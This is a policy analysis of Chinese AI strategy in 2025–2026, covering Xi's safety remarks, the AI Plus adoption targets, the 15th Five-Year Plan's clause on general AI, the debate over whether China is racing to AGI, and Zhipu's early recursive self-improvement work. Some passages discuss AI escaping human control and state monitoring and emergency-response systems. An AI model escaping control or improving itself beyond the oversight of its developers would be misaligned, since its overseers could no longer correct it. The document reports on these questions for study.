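Xi then said that AI brought "unprecedented risks and challenges". He called for faster work on laws and ethical rules, and for systems for technology monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, write in the DigiChina forum that no Chinese leader had called AI risks "unprecedented" before, and that a whole paragraph on safety was unusual in a text of this rank. They add that the 2021 ethics code and a February 2025 national emergency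 plan already contained similar mechanisms.

Xi did not say what the new systems should watch for. Scott Singer, in the same forum, calls the passage Xi's most direct acknowledgement yet of AI safety concerns. Helen Toner of CSET emphasizes that Xinhua's summary does not mention language models, AGI or superintelligence. According to ChinaTalk, the passage resembles the language of the China AI Safety and Development Association, which launched in February 2025 and wanted warning thresholds for potentially catastrophic AI. The resemblance may suggest that Xi had such risks in mind, but an official who read only Xinhua's summary could have applied his warning to deepfakes or job losses.

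Xi could call for faster progress on chips and closer supervision of AI in one speech partly because he used the same word, 可控 ("controllable"), for both aims. He wanted China's chips and software to be 自主可控, which CSET translates as "autonomously controllable" and DigiChina's editor explains as free of troublesome foreign dependence. He also wanted AI itself to be safe, reliable and 可控. The first phrase refers to the danger that a foreign government will cut off the supply, and the second to the danger that AI will do harm.

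The two demands would conflict only if the monitoring system found a dangerous ability in the best Chinese model while an American rival was ahead. Officials would then have to choose between holding the model back and catching up. Xi did not mention this case, and the published summary contains no guidance on which to choose.

### AI Plus and its targets

The State Council turned the emphasis on applications into a full policy in a document dated 21 August 2025 and released on 26 August. Earlier versions of AI Plus had been little more than a slogan, but the State Council (2025) named six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance, and global cooperation. It put the NDRC, the planning agency, in charge of coordination.

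Under the plan, officials are to encourage scientific models, farm drones, virtual teachers, AI-assisted diagnosis and early warning of disasters. Sheehan's *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?* highlights some odder items, such as AI for philosophy research and companionship. The State Council also promised in the plan to help developing countries build up their AI, a month after Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation.

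The policy's best-known targets are for the "penetration rate" of new-generation smart devices and AI agents, which is to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. For 2035 the State Council gave no percentage, only the goal of a fully "intelligent" economy and society. The devices include smart cars, AI phones and computers, robots, household appliances and wearables. The Chinese text leaves this list open by adding 等应用 ("and other such applications"), though CSET's translation makes it sound complete.

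It is also unclear what the 70% is a percentage of. The United States Studies Centre, a research institute in Sydney, found no guidance on how to measure penetration. In *China Releases “AI Plus” Policy*, Geopolitechs interprets the number as the share of people in China who use such products, and compares it to the spread of mobile payments between 2015 and 2018. It could equally be a share of companies or of devices sold. In 2026 ministries introduced national standards that define AI devices and grade how intelligent they are, according to China Electronics News. They help settle which products count, but don't specify what the 70% is a share of.

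Later statistics show how much this matters. The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2026) put AI adoption among manufacturers above a minimum size at just over 30% in August 2026. A few months later, the NDRC said that AI's penetration of "key industries" had passed 80%, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026). These figures could both be correct if the first is a share of firms and the second counts an industry once some of its firms use AI. The State Council's targets use a different rate from either of these.

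Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, a Berlin think tank on China, writes in *China's next five-year bet on AI* that the percentages signal to officials and firms where to direct their effort, and that plans for individual sectors and provinces contain the details. The industry ministry's plan for software, for example, sets measurable targets. By 2028, it aims for 100 flagship AI agents and for AI development platforms in more than 20,000 large software companies, according to ChinaTechNews' *National 'AI Plus Software' Blueprint Promoted as China's State Council Accelerates Integration* (2026).

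The policy's main text covers safety in its fourteenth and last point. There the State Council repeated Xi's demand for monitoring, risk warning and emergency response almost word for word, turning language from his speech into instructions for ministries within four months. The risks it named were opaque models, false output and biased algorithms. It did not mention general AI or machines that escape control, which the cybersecurity committee TC260 took up a few weeks later in the second edition of its safety framework.

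### Does wide use beat a better model?

AI Plus rests on the theory that a model adds to national wealth only when hospitals, factories and offices use it, and China has more factories than any other country. Use also produces data, income and practical knowledge that developers can use to build better models. The State Council made this last step explicit, writing that demand for new applications should lead to breakthroughs in science and technology. The researcher Kristy Loke, in the DigiChina forum, concludes that China sees its contest with the United States as one it can win through adoption, rather than as "a race toward the elusive artificial general intelligence".

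But if an American company were first to build AI that could do most intellectual work, including the research needed to build better AI, its lead might grow every month while Chinese factories installed the older models available to them. Wide adoption of those models would then be worth little. Triolo's account suggests that Chinese leaders know this argument and fear it is right.

The chip shortage makes the problem worse because it affects use as well as training, and AI Plus requires running models cheaply for hundreds of millions of people. In July 2026 Huawei showed a system that links 8,192 of its chips to make up for the weakness of each one. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* judges this an expensive but workable way to train models, and much less effective at lowering the cost of running them.

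Defenders of the Chinese approach can cite R1 as evidence that being first brings only a short advantage. DeepSeek matched a leading American model despite having worse access to chips, and R1's open weights made that ability available to every province. Defenders can also argue that changing how factories and hospitals operate is slow and much harder for a rival to copy, and that a country that has done it gains more from each new model. The State Council document that promoted adoption also called for new model designs, better AI chips and "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters.

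This reply is persuasive as long as the leaders' advantage stays small. It fails if one developer's AI starts to speed up its own improvement and followers can no longer keep up. The State Council did not discuss that possibility in AI Plus. Which side is right depends on how AI research develops, not on whether China meets its adoption targets.

There is also reason to doubt that China is especially good at adopting AI. A second DigiChina *Forum*, on the five-year plan of 2026, cites a state-backed think tank's estimate that cloud utilization is about 28% in China and 60% in the United States. Companies usually rent AI through the cloud, so low cloud use is a handicap. Arcesati adds that rigid bureaucracies and state companies may struggle to change how they work, and that output per worker would be a better measure of success than the number of robots in use.

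### Carnegie's cycle of control and growth

Singer and Sheehan, the Carnegie researchers, offer a general explanation of when Beijing promotes AI and when it restrains it. When leaders feel technologically weak, they loosen the rules in order to grow, and when they feel strong, they reassert control. The economy affects the timing, because a crackdown is easier to afford in good years. They divide the period since 2017 into four parts:

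| Period | Economy | Leaders' view of Chinese AI | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Growth of about 6.5% a year | Catching up | Heavy investment, few rules |
| 2020 to late 2022 | Growth of 8.4% in 2021 | Level with the US in key areas | Crackdown on technology firms, rules on algorithms |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Growth of 3.1% in 2022, high youth unemployment | Behind, after ChatGPT | Softer rules, delay of a national AI law |
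| From early 2025 | Weak | Back at the frontier | Undecided |

The evidence is strongest for the two middle periods. In the first, officials stopped the stock market listing of the payments company Ant, fined Alibaba $2.8 billion and all but destroyed a private tutoring industry worth tens of billions of dollars. After ChatGPT appeared and growth collapsed, they rewrote their draft rules on generative AI to suit developers. The reversal was quick, and its timing fits the theory.

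Singer and Sheehan write that confidence and growth moved together until 2025, but from 2017 to 2020 the economy was healthy while leaders still thought they were behind in AI, and policy was loose. This suggests that confidence in the technology affects policy more than the growth rate does. The crackdown also had causes outside AI, including Xi's campaign against inequality and the Party's centenary in 2021. With only three completed periods, it is hard to tell a recurring cycle from a series of particular events.

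In 2025 there were signs of both tighter control over AI and stronger support for it. Singer and Sheehan report that provincial authorities began to screen DeepSeek's would-be investors and told headhunters not to approach its staff, and that some employees reportedly had to hand in their passports. Regulators also adopted the rules on labelling AI-generated content. The government then launched AI Plus, its most ambitious promotion of AI since 2017.

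Officials were even more confident in 2026. On 3 November the NDRC told reporters that China led the world in the speed of AI development and the scale of AI use, according to People's Daily Online's *中国、AIの発展速度と応用規模で世界をリード* (2026). Wang Ruomeng of the NDRC promised to deepen AI Plus and strengthen regulation over the same five years, which was not the crackdown that a simple version of the cycle would predict. Local governments were short of cash and many AI companies were struggling to make a profit, so officials had good reason not to repeat the 2021 crackdown.

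Beijing was increasing its push for both growth and control in 2026, so the year does not fit a swing from one to the other. It fits Singer and Sheehan's description of a government with strong technology and a weak economy, but that description allows for almost any outcome. A better test would be a year in which the economy recovered and leaders still felt confident about AI. If the theory is right, they would tighten control even if that hindered AI Plus.

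## March 2026: general AI enters the Five-Year Plan

The government pursued both growth and control in the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030 and is the first to mention general AI. The mention is half a sentence in a chapter on computing power, algorithms and data: "explore development paths for general AI" (探索通用人工智能发展路径). The other half encourages innovation in AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision), embodied intelligence (AI that controls robots and other machines) and two other technologies.

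The 15th Five-Year Plan is the first five-year plan to use the Chinese phrase for general AI. The phrase had already appeared in a list of research topics in the State Council's 2017 plan, which ranks below the five-year plans. In Trivium China's *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance*, Kendra Schaefer overlooks that earlier use in calling the new one the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document.

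### What "exploring" requires

The plan's verb for general AI is 探索 (*tansuo*, "explore"), which it also uses for spring and autumn school holidays, a longer period of compulsory education and offshore computing facilities. In each case, officials may study or try out something that the leadership has not yet decided to do. A research grant or a pilot project would satisfy the clause on general AI, which contains no date, budget, responsible ministry or definition. The English translation from EUCLERA, a project on Chinese legal reform, may give a stronger impression. Its *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)* has "actively exploring pathways towards general AI", but "actively" is not in the Chinese.

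The wording on most other AI subjects is firmer:

| Subject | Chinese wording | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| General AI | 探索 | Explore development paths |
| Ultra-large computing clusters | 论证建设 | Study the case for building them |
| Agents and embodied AI | 鼓励 | Encourage innovation |
| Management of AI risk | 推动建立 | Promote the creation of a system |
| AI Plus | 全面实施 | Implement in full |
| Chips | 采取超常规措施 | Take extraordinary measures to achieve decisive breakthroughs |

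The plan's last chapter requires officials to assign responsibility for binding indicators and for tasks in public services, environmental protection and security. For industrial development, they only have to create favourable conditions, and the clause on general AI fits best in that group. None of the plan's 20 headline indicators measures AI. The nearest is the share of the economy that comes from core digital industries, which should rise from 10.5% to 12.5% by 2030. The government treats that figure as an expectation, not a binding target.

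The clause could still direct money to general AI. The same chapter gives the plan's major tasks and projects priority for central government funds, and a laboratory seeking a grant for general AI can now cite the country's main planning document. Charles Sun of Yale also argues, in DigiChina's specialist forum *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), that the state creates conditions under which companies follow national priorities before they are formally required to.

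A second, less noticed reference appears in a box on frontier science. Under brain research, the drafters promise to "build a brain-inspired general intelligence system". This line comes at least as close to AGI as the "exploring" clause, which Johanna Costigan describes in the DigiChina forum as the closest the plan gets, and "build" is a much stronger verb. The planned system may be modest, since brain-inspired computing is an established research field that copies features of the nervous system, and the rest of the entry is about brain diseases and devices that read neural activity. Still, the line shows that the planners had more than one kind of general AI in mind.

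### How much of the plan is about AI

Counts of how often the plan mentions AI differ, apparently because some leave out the boxes that list projects in more detail. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* gives 30 mentions, which matches the main text alone. The *China Bulletin* (2026) of the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, gives "over 50". In the DigiChina forum, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an economics think tank in Washington, reports 52 mentions, up from six in the previous plan, from 2021.

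The 2026 plan puts more emphasis on using AI than the 2021 plan, which treated it mainly as a field of frontier research. It devotes a whole chapter to AI Plus and related uses of digital technology, with a box on the same six fields that the State Council named in 2025. It calls for China to seize the "commanding heights" (制高点) of AI's industrial applications. The plan also uses this military metaphor for science and technology as a whole, but applies it to AI in particular only for industrial use.

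The plan uses its strongest language for chips, calling for "extraordinary measures". Schaefer complains that the drafters never explain the phrase, and she looks for clues in *Study Times*, the newspaper of the Central Party School, which trains senior officials. An article there cited the American and European chip acts as examples of governments using legislation, massive subsidies and localization requirements to compete. The boxes in the plan are more technical and cover advanced manufacturing processes, key equipment, processors and high-density memory, as well as AI chips and the basic software that runs on them.

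The plan lists embodied intelligence with quantum technology, nuclear fusion and 6G among the industries of the future. It calls for shared training grounds for robots, faster commercialization of humanoids, and software that joins a "large brain" for planning to a "small brain" for movement. It also calls for wide adoption of AI agents in software, finance, business services and logistics. The State Council had already set adoption targets for agents in August 2025, so their inclusion in the plan within months of becoming popular is less startling than Schaefer finds it.

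Provinces and cities soon turned the emphasis on using AI into numerical targets. In July 2026, the Chongqing municipal government's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026) set a goal of more than 250 billion yuan for the core industries of the city's "intelligent economy" by 2030. It also took on the national target of over 90% adoption of AI devices and agents. These targets carry more force than a commitment to "exploring" because a mayor can clearly fail to meet them.

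### Safety in the plan

Most of a section in the new plan covers AI regulation, whereas the 2021 plan had only one brief reference to innovation in AI safety technology. The government intends to improve AI laws and ethical guidelines, and to strengthen the existing algorithm registration, transparency rules and security assessments. It will also explore rules on who owns AI-generated work and who is liable when a system causes harm.

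Two other items relate more closely to the problem of control. The first is a system for managing AI risk over the "full life cycle", which means checking an AI system at every stage, from design and training data to use and retirement. The second is a framework for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, in wording Xi had used in April 2025. In principle, monitoring would detect signs of trouble, and a warning would go to people who could carry out a prepared response, such as taking a service offline. The plan does not specify who would do the monitoring, what would trigger a warning or who could order a shutdown.

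The only abuses the section names are misuse of data, deepfakes and breaches of privacy. The term *shikong* (loss of control) does not appear in the plan's main text. The part on national security puts political security first and does not mention AI. Elsewhere, the drafters want AI to improve early warning and command in public security work. They also mention AI's effect on jobs several times, a danger that officials were already preparing a separate policy to address.

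One research item in the plan, interpretability, could help people keep control of advanced systems. Interpretability is the study of why a model produces the output it does, and engineers who understand this have a better chance of finding a harmful tendency before it causes damage. A box in the plan lists it among key algorithms without mentioning that purpose.

The plan names no specific AI dangers, probably because the leadership had agreed on mechanisms for handling AI risks but not on which risks mattered most. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* defends the omission as sensible in a document that has to remain relevant for five years, and a list written in early 2026 would have aged quickly. But the drafters specified gallium oxide semiconductors and 50-gigabit optical networks, so this explanation seems less likely.

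### The work reports of the same month

Premier Li Qiang delivered his annual *Report on the Work of the Government* (2026) on 5 March. According to Xinhua's *China to create new forms of smart economy* (2026), he promised to expand AI Plus, speed up the spread of AI devices and agents, and encourage large-scale commercial use. He also praised China's open-source models and pledged to support the communities that develop them. For the first time in such a report, he called for better AI governance.

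Li did not mention general AI. Costigan infers that Beijing regards it as a longer-term goal, important enough for the five-year plan but not for the one-year plan. The inference is sound as far as timing goes. The work report lists what ministries should deliver by December, and nobody expected them to deliver general AI by then, so the omission does not show that officials had no interest in the subject.

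The NDRC's report to the same meeting called for progress on AI legislation and faster construction of a framework to prevent and control AI safety risks. A year earlier, the NDRC had asked only for safety and ethics to be part of AI research and use. The legislature's Standing Committee was less ambitious and promised "legislative research", almost exactly as it had in 2025, so a comprehensive AI law did not seem close. At a press conference, the NDRC's head, Zheng Shanjie, cited a projection that AI-related industries would exceed 10 trillion yuan by 2030. The State Council had set the same figure in 2017.

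The most direct warning about control came from Qi Xiangdong, chairman of the cybersecurity company Qi-Anxin and a delegate to the advisory body that meets alongside the legislature. He said AI could escape human control as it gained "superhuman" abilities and wider permissions, and could make cyberattacks much easier. He wanted more use of AI in cyber defence, which his company sells. Miao Wei, a former industry minister, proposed in *People's Daily* that several departments jointly prepare for AI emergencies and hold regular drills. Neither man was setting policy, but Miao's drills would put into practice the "emergency response" that the plan mentions but does not define.

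### China's strengths and weaknesses, according to a Party journal

In June 2026 *Hongqi Wengao*, a sister journal of *Qiushi*, published a franker account of China's competitive position. Yang Jianlei, a computing professor at Beihang University in Beijing, wrote it as one of the three essays in *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026) (roughly, "The stronger AI gets, what do we need more?"). Yang signed the essay and the editors offered the set for readers' reference, so it is a scholar's opinion in a Party journal rather than an official assessment.

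Three of Yang's five strengths also appear in the five-year plan: data, a complete industrial base and many places to apply AI. The other two are plentiful electricity and the state's power to concentrate resources. The weaknesses he lists mostly have to be inferred from the plan. China still depends on foreign high-end training chips. Its own chips and software do not yet form a mature ecosystem, and foreign companies lead the main software frameworks for building models. It also has too few people in basic research. Yang sees a habit of "following" behind all these weaknesses, in which Chinese engineers improve on other people's approaches but rarely develop new ones.

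**Electricity** is the strength best supported by figures. Jeremy Wallace of Johns Hopkins University writes in the DigiChina forum that China added about 950 gigawatts of solar capacity from 2021 to 2025, including 315 in 2025. Averaged over day and night, panels produce perhaps an eighth of their rated output, so the 2025 additions are equivalent to about 40 gigawatts of continuous supply. *人工智能产业发展研究报告(2025年)* (2026), by the state research institute CAICT, says AI computing has entered "gigawatt-level" competition. The panels added in 2025 could therefore generate as much electricity as dozens of gigawatt-scale data centers use.

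Other users also want that power, and data centres need it at night. Wallace adds that clean electricity has been covering the growth in demand but displacing little coal. The remaining difficulty is mostly coordination. In February, Li Qiang told a State Council study session to coordinate electricity better with data and computing power.

**Chips** are China's weakness, and cheap electricity only partly offsets it. Cheap power makes less efficient processors more affordable to run, and Sun reports that subsidies have cut power costs by up to half for some data centres that use Chinese chips. The finance ministry has also proposed a 20% price advantage for domestic products when the state compares bids. With this kind of help, Alibaba's cloud company has shipped hundreds of thousands of its own AI chips and serves more than 400 clients from clusters built on Chinese hardware.

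Judging by these numbers, Chinese chips have a market, but using them to train a leading model is harder. The USCC repeats industry reports that the authorities pushed DeepSeek to train R1's successor on Huawei chips. The company reportedly ran into unstable performance, slow connections between chips and shortcomings in Huawei's software. If the reports are right, DeepSeek encountered two of the weaknesses Yang described. A ministry can pay for more chips, but getting them to work well together takes years of debugging.

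**Compute** is also a reason to doubt the state's power to concentrate resources. Schaefer writes in the DigiChina forum that local governments raced to build data centres to meet targets, often without regard for the power grid or actual demand, and that many state bodies bought their own machines instead of renting capacity. This contradicts Yang's claim that China's system avoids wasteful duplication. To reduce this waste, the five-year plan includes a national network to send work to idle machines, more central control over where centres go, and a push toward public cloud services. Beijing can certainly concentrate resources once it decides to, but here it was fixing a problem that its own targets had helped to cause.

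China does have **the industrial base**, though this does not guarantee good products. Wang Xinyu and Zhang Han (2026), two Chinese reporters, cite industry ministry figures of more than 140 humanoid robot makers and more than 330 models in 2025. These makers struggle to build two robots that behave alike. One founder told a Beijing conference that his company's robots had moved abnormally because workers had spread glue unevenly inside the motors. Factories are good at solving such problems, and China has many factories, so Yang's confidence is reasonable on this point.

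**Data** is harder to judge. Schaefer thinks government records could give Chinese developers a meaningful advantage if the state opens them for training. Yang concedes that many companies have data they are afraid to use or cannot use well. The plan promises a system for the reasonable use of training data, so part of this strength is still only planned.

Chinese developers were following closely by the spring of 2026. *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (Chen, 2026) reports that they had made seven of the 28 smartest language models in one index as of 10 March. OpenAI and Anthropic have accused Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of using fraudulent accounts to train models on the output of American ones, a technique known as distillation. If the accusation is true, it supports Yang's diagnosis of a habit of following, because distillation works only while there is a better model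 to copy. The planners' remedy is to raise research spending by more than 7% a year and give companies more say in national projects. Ben Murphy, a translator at CSET, explains in the DigiChina forum that an unusually large share of Chinese breakthroughs happens in state universities and institutes, far from the firms that could use them.

Yang recommends that China stop imitating the American method. He warns against "large-model worship" (大模型崇拜) and the "brute-force aesthetics" of piling up chips and electricity, and recommends smaller, specialized models that get more out of each unit of computing power. This may be good advice, but China would feel less need to follow it if it weren't short of chips. Yang also rejects the idea that AI is a form of "digital life" and fears that panic about machines replacing people could lead to strategic misjudgment. Like the planners, he still wants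 monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

### A commitment to AGI, or a hedge?

Some readers took the clause on general AI as a declaration of intent, as in the forum post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*. The plan's high rank supports this reading. It also includes studies for ultra-large computing clusters and the brain-inspired system. Chorzempa compares its language about winning "strategic initiative in fierce international competition" to that of the American AI action plan. The USCC reads the clause as a call for several routes to general AI, backed by basic research.

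Schaefer is more cautious. She thinks the word "exploring" suggests that Beijing is not convinced that making today's models larger is the only way to more general AI, and that it may not want to tie national strategy to a contested idea. Costigan thinks it is prudent to mention AGI without staking everything on it. Chen finds the plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued" compared with the success of Chinese developers. Even the forum post notes that general AI got less than half a sentence in a 140-page document, and suggests that the drafters may not have understood how important it would be.

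That suspicion may be right, but it isn't needed to explain Beijing's position. A government short of advanced chips has good reason both to look for a route to general AI that needs fewer of them and to avoid promising that it will find one. On this view, the USCC and Schaefer describe the same choice. Beijing wants to keep general AI within reach, doubts that it can or should get there by the American method, and has so far committed very little money or authority to the search.

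The plan's wording on general AI suggests caution more than commitment, since the drafters wrote firm orders about chips and AI Plus but not about general AI. Later decisions could change that. The government is due to follow the five-year plan with more detailed national plans for particular fields, and one of these could set a budget and a deadline for general AI and make a ministry responsible for it. Approval of the ultra-large clusters would be stronger evidence of commitment, particularly if they were mainly for training new models rather than running existing ones for hospitals and factories.

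## Is China racing to AGI? The dispute of 2025 and 2026

People who ask whether China is racing to AGI often conflate three questions: whether Chinese companies are trying to build it, whether the Chinese state wants it, and whether either behaves as though it must get there first. The answers can differ, because a company can aim at AGI while its government mostly wants better factories, and a government that wants AGI may be content to have it a year or two after the Americans. Racing means spending more, moving faster or accepting more danger to be first, which makes sense only to someone who thinks coming second is worth little.

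By late 2026 several leading Chinese companies were openly aiming at AGI. The state treated general AI as a research topic but put far more money and authority behind chips and the use of AI. There was little sign that the companies or the state thought they had to be first, though the companies had started to react quickly to American advances.

The question matters in the United States because people cite the supposed race as a reason not to slow down AI development. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) says he often hears that America cannot slow down unless China does, and that China will not. Many of the people who make this argument first tell him that they are not China experts.

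### The case that Beijing is not racing

In September 2025, *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, published in The Wire China, called the idea of an escalating race "powerful, yet misleading". It argued that American companies were racing, while China's AI strategy served long-term development.

A year later, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment made a related point to Thompson, that Americans fit every safety incident and solved mathematics problem into a story about how close AGI is. He thinks China's leaders look at the same events "without the conclusion in mind", and that Xi sees AI as a way to improve a huge number of industries. Sheehan still calls AI "far and away the technology they care the most about", a stronger claim than ChinaTalk's judgement in early 2025 that it was one priority among many.

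The sceptic in ChinaTalk's staged debate relies more on what the government has done. Baidu had a demonstration version of its Ernie chatbot in March 2023, but couldn't release it to the public until the internet regulator finished its rules and granted a licence months later. On this argument, a government in a hurry would have let Baidu launch sooner. But the wait delayed the chatbot's release and not the research behind it, which weakens the example. ChinaTalk still judged that the sceptic had won, mainly because it saw no evidence that senior policymakers expected AGI soon and no central project to build it.

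Kyle Chan of Brookings told a committee of the US House of Representatives in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers want a general-purpose technology that will speed up many sectors, and that AGI is not their goal (Chan 2026, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*). He said China is racing instead to make models cheaper to run, to get people to use them, and to put AI into cars, drones and robots.

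Chan attributes these choices partly to policy and partly to a shortage of chips and capital. The shortage gives the other side its best reply, because a company that cannot buy enough chips for a giant model will naturally praise efficiency, and might stop if it could get them. China's conduct therefore reflects both its limited resources and its aims, and the two are hard to separate while export controls last.

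### The case that it is

Matthew Johnson's October 2025 article for the Jamestown Foundation is the fullest argument that the state pursues AGI. He thinks wide use of AI and frontier research are compatible. In his view, use brings in money and political support, while research frees China from foreign technology and opens a path to AGI. If he is right, AI Plus is not evidence against an AGI programme, because a government that wanted both wide use and AGI would also have written it.

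He also lists institutions. In 2020 the city of Beijing and two ministries backed a new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) to build "general intelligent agents" with people's core mental abilities. Inner Mongolia and Anhui held general AI competitions in late 2023. One drew more than 120 companies and the other 300 project teams. The Chinese Academy of Sciences opened a centre for AGI software in 2024. In April 2025 Shanghai invited proposals in five branches of general AI, including embodied and brain-inspired intelligence.

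Johnson is less convincing on national policy. In June 2025 the industry ministry told officials to plan for both "general large models" (通用大模型) and models for particular industries. A general large model is the kind behind an ordinary chatbot, so this instruction does not show that AGI had entered national industrial strategy, as Johnson concludes. He reads AI Plus as a plan for "applied AGI", although the State Council did not mention general AI in it. He also writes that national policy in 2017 and 2018 did not use the Chinese term for AGI, even though he has just quoted the term from the 2017 plan.

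The local programmes are real and numerous, but most are small. They support the claim that parts of the state want general AI, but provide little evidence of how urgently they want it. Johnson himself denies that China is attempting a "quixotic moonshot".

Hannas, Chang and Chou (2025), in *Wuhan's AI Development*, write that DeepSeek's success confirms that China and the United States are in a race to build AGI. Their own evidence comes from one inland city, Wuhan. In 2021 the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, Huawei and a Wuhan development zone announced a platform for "autonomously controllable" general AI. The next year Peking University helped found an institute there to build a "large-scale social simulator", a virtual society of millions of people in which officials could try out policies. The simulator's first version was running by October 2024.

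The developers expect AI to become more general by working in Wuhan's factories and services and learning from the results, and then to spread to the rest of the country. Wide use is thus the proposed method for reaching AGI. The Wuhan example supports Johnson's main point better than his own reading of the national plans does.

The obvious objection is that Wuhan has too little computing power. Its main AI computing centre had a capacity of 400 petaflops in September 2024. If that figure counts 16-bit operations, as is usual for such centres, it equals roughly 400 of Nvidia's H100 chips, far too few to train a leading model. Hannas and his colleagues would answer that this approach needs less computing power, and BIGAI's slogan is "small data, big tasks". But nobody has yet produced general AI that way. To support the word "race", Hannas and his colleagues rely on DeepSeek's statement of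 purpose and a list of institutions doing AGI research, which are evidence that these organisations are pursuing AGI but not that they are hurrying.

Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute told Thompson that Chinese companies are more "AGI-pilled" than people believe, meaning more convinced that AGI is coming and will transform the world. DeepSeek and Moonshot name AGI as a goal, and other companies discuss self-improving AI on calls with investors. Chorzempa added that Chinese companies see themselves as fast followers. In his account, they think American developers are doing the hard work on alignment and security, which Chinese companies can build on later.

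Sheehan's and Chorzempa's claims are compatible because one is about the leadership and the other is about companies. Much of the wider dispute has the same cause. In *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, written after the Five-Year Plan of March 2026, Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab answers all three questions separately.

| Author | Do companies aim at AGI? | Does the state? | Is China racing to be first? |
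|---|---|---|---|
| Sheehan | Not discussed | AGI does not anchor its policy | Rivalry is real, but he doubts that first place is decisive |
| Chan | Some, including DeepSeek and Alibaba | No | It is running other races |
| Chorzempa | Yes, more than most people think | Not discussed | Companies see themselves as fast followers |
| Qian | A growing number | "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled" | Not yet |
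| Jamestown Foundation | Yes, in line with the state | Yes, centrally | Yes, as a contest between political systems |
| Hannas and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### What DeepSeek's founder told investors

Liang Wenfeng said publicly before 2025 that DeepSeek's goal was AGI. Minutes leaked in late July 2026 give a longer account of his plans, from a four-hour online meeting with investors that May, during the company's first outside fundraising. The Yicai reporter Zhang noted in *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* that neither Liang nor the company had confirmed the minutes. Bloomberg had not verified them either, according to its report carried by Fortune (2026).

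The leak is probably broadly genuine. According to Fortune, DeepSeek suspended its next funding round partly because Liang was frustrated by online reports of his comments. The month after the meeting, before the leak, a source had also told the South China Morning Post that he repeatedly stressed AGI to the investors. The exact words are less certain, especially in translation.

The Low Down, a business newsletter, translated part of the question-and-answer session. Liang said DeepSeek now wants each model to be useful first of all to its own researchers, so they can build the next version faster. He called this the fastest route to AGI. The models do not yet work on their own, but he said they were already very useful alongside people.

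Liang thinks the main obstacle is continual learning, a model's ability to keep learning after training. He admitted that nobody had found a method that works. According to the minutes, he expects progress to run from step-by-step reasoning to agents, then continual learning, then a self-evolving "singularity", and finally robots. He does not expect a sudden jump, but thinks progress could become "non-linear" once AI speeds up AI research.

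Liang's plan is ambitious, but ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* notes that he does not sound like a man racing against time. It says his researchers rarely work overtime and choose about half of their own work, and that the dangers of AGI never came up in the four hours. It suggests that someone who is behind has an interest in believing the race is far from over, which may explain some of his calm.

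DeepSeek's fundraising suggests more urgency. Liang had funded the company from his own wealth for three years, but The Information reported in June 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos model had "spooked" it into raising money. He appears unwilling to fall far behind, whether or not he cares about coming first.

Liang also told the investors that the government would not give him "a single cent". ChinaTalk thinks he wanted to assure them that he would manage money carefully. The claim was not quite true of the state as a whole, since the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund took part in the same round. Asia Society describes DeepSeek as partly state-owned and says its valuation depends on expected state support. Liang contributed about 20 billion of the roughly 50 billion yuan himself, which kept him in control of the company's direction.

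### Self-improving AI at Zhipu, Tencent and others

Recursive self-improvement is a repeating loop in which AI does the research that makes the next AI better. It is the main reason to think that coming first could matter, because a developer whose models improved each other might get further and further ahead of everyone else. Chow (2026) reports in *China races against US for AI's holy grail* that Chinese developers began to discuss it in public in the first half of 2026. In March, Luo Fuli, who leads Xiaomi's work on AI models, told a state-backed forum full of policymakers that "self-evolution" would be the biggest trend of the coming year.

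Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, has committed itself furthest. Its founder, Tang Jie, announced an internal plan for AGI research called "Touch High" in July 2026, according to TechNode's *Zhipu AI founder outlines Touch High plan for AGI research* (2026). In September the company raised 33.5 billion yuan. 华尔街见闻's *智谱提前剧透GLM-6.0* (roughly, "Zhipu gives an early look at GLM-6.0") describes the notice to the Hong Kong stock exchange, in which Zhipu promised a "fully self-training" system. The next model would train in an environment built by the previous one, in three ways:

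- models would generate and check much of their own training data, with people inspecting samples;
- agents would turn real work into practice tasks, attempt them and write the tests that mark the answers;
- models would improve the software on which they train and run.

The notice assigned 60% of the money to the next model, the self-training system and computing infrastructure combined. Chinese headlines said the whole 60% would go to self-improvement, but the part for self-improvement alone could be much smaller.

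A few days later Tang reported a first result. 凤凰网's *唐杰发文：智谱实现了RSI的最小循环* (2026) (roughly, "Tang Jie posts that Zhipu has achieved the smallest loop of RSI") says that in two weeks Zhipu's models roughly tripled the rate at which the company's servers could answer requests. Yicai reported that an agent running on one of the models did most of the work. In one case the agent traced a delay through code in two programming languages, and its fix cut the share of running time spent moving data from over 30% to under 1%. In another it found code that did the same calculation four times.

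Tang wrote that Zhipu was still far from recursive self-improvement, and that people still set the goals, built the feedback systems and reviewed every risky change. The agent made an existing model cheaper to run rather than creating a more capable one. The savings could pay for more research, but Zhipu has not shown that one round of improvement makes the next round faster, which a runaway loop would require. At its results briefing on 31 August, covered by National Business Daily, the company listed self-evolving AI as the last of five stages and placed itself between the second and the fourth.

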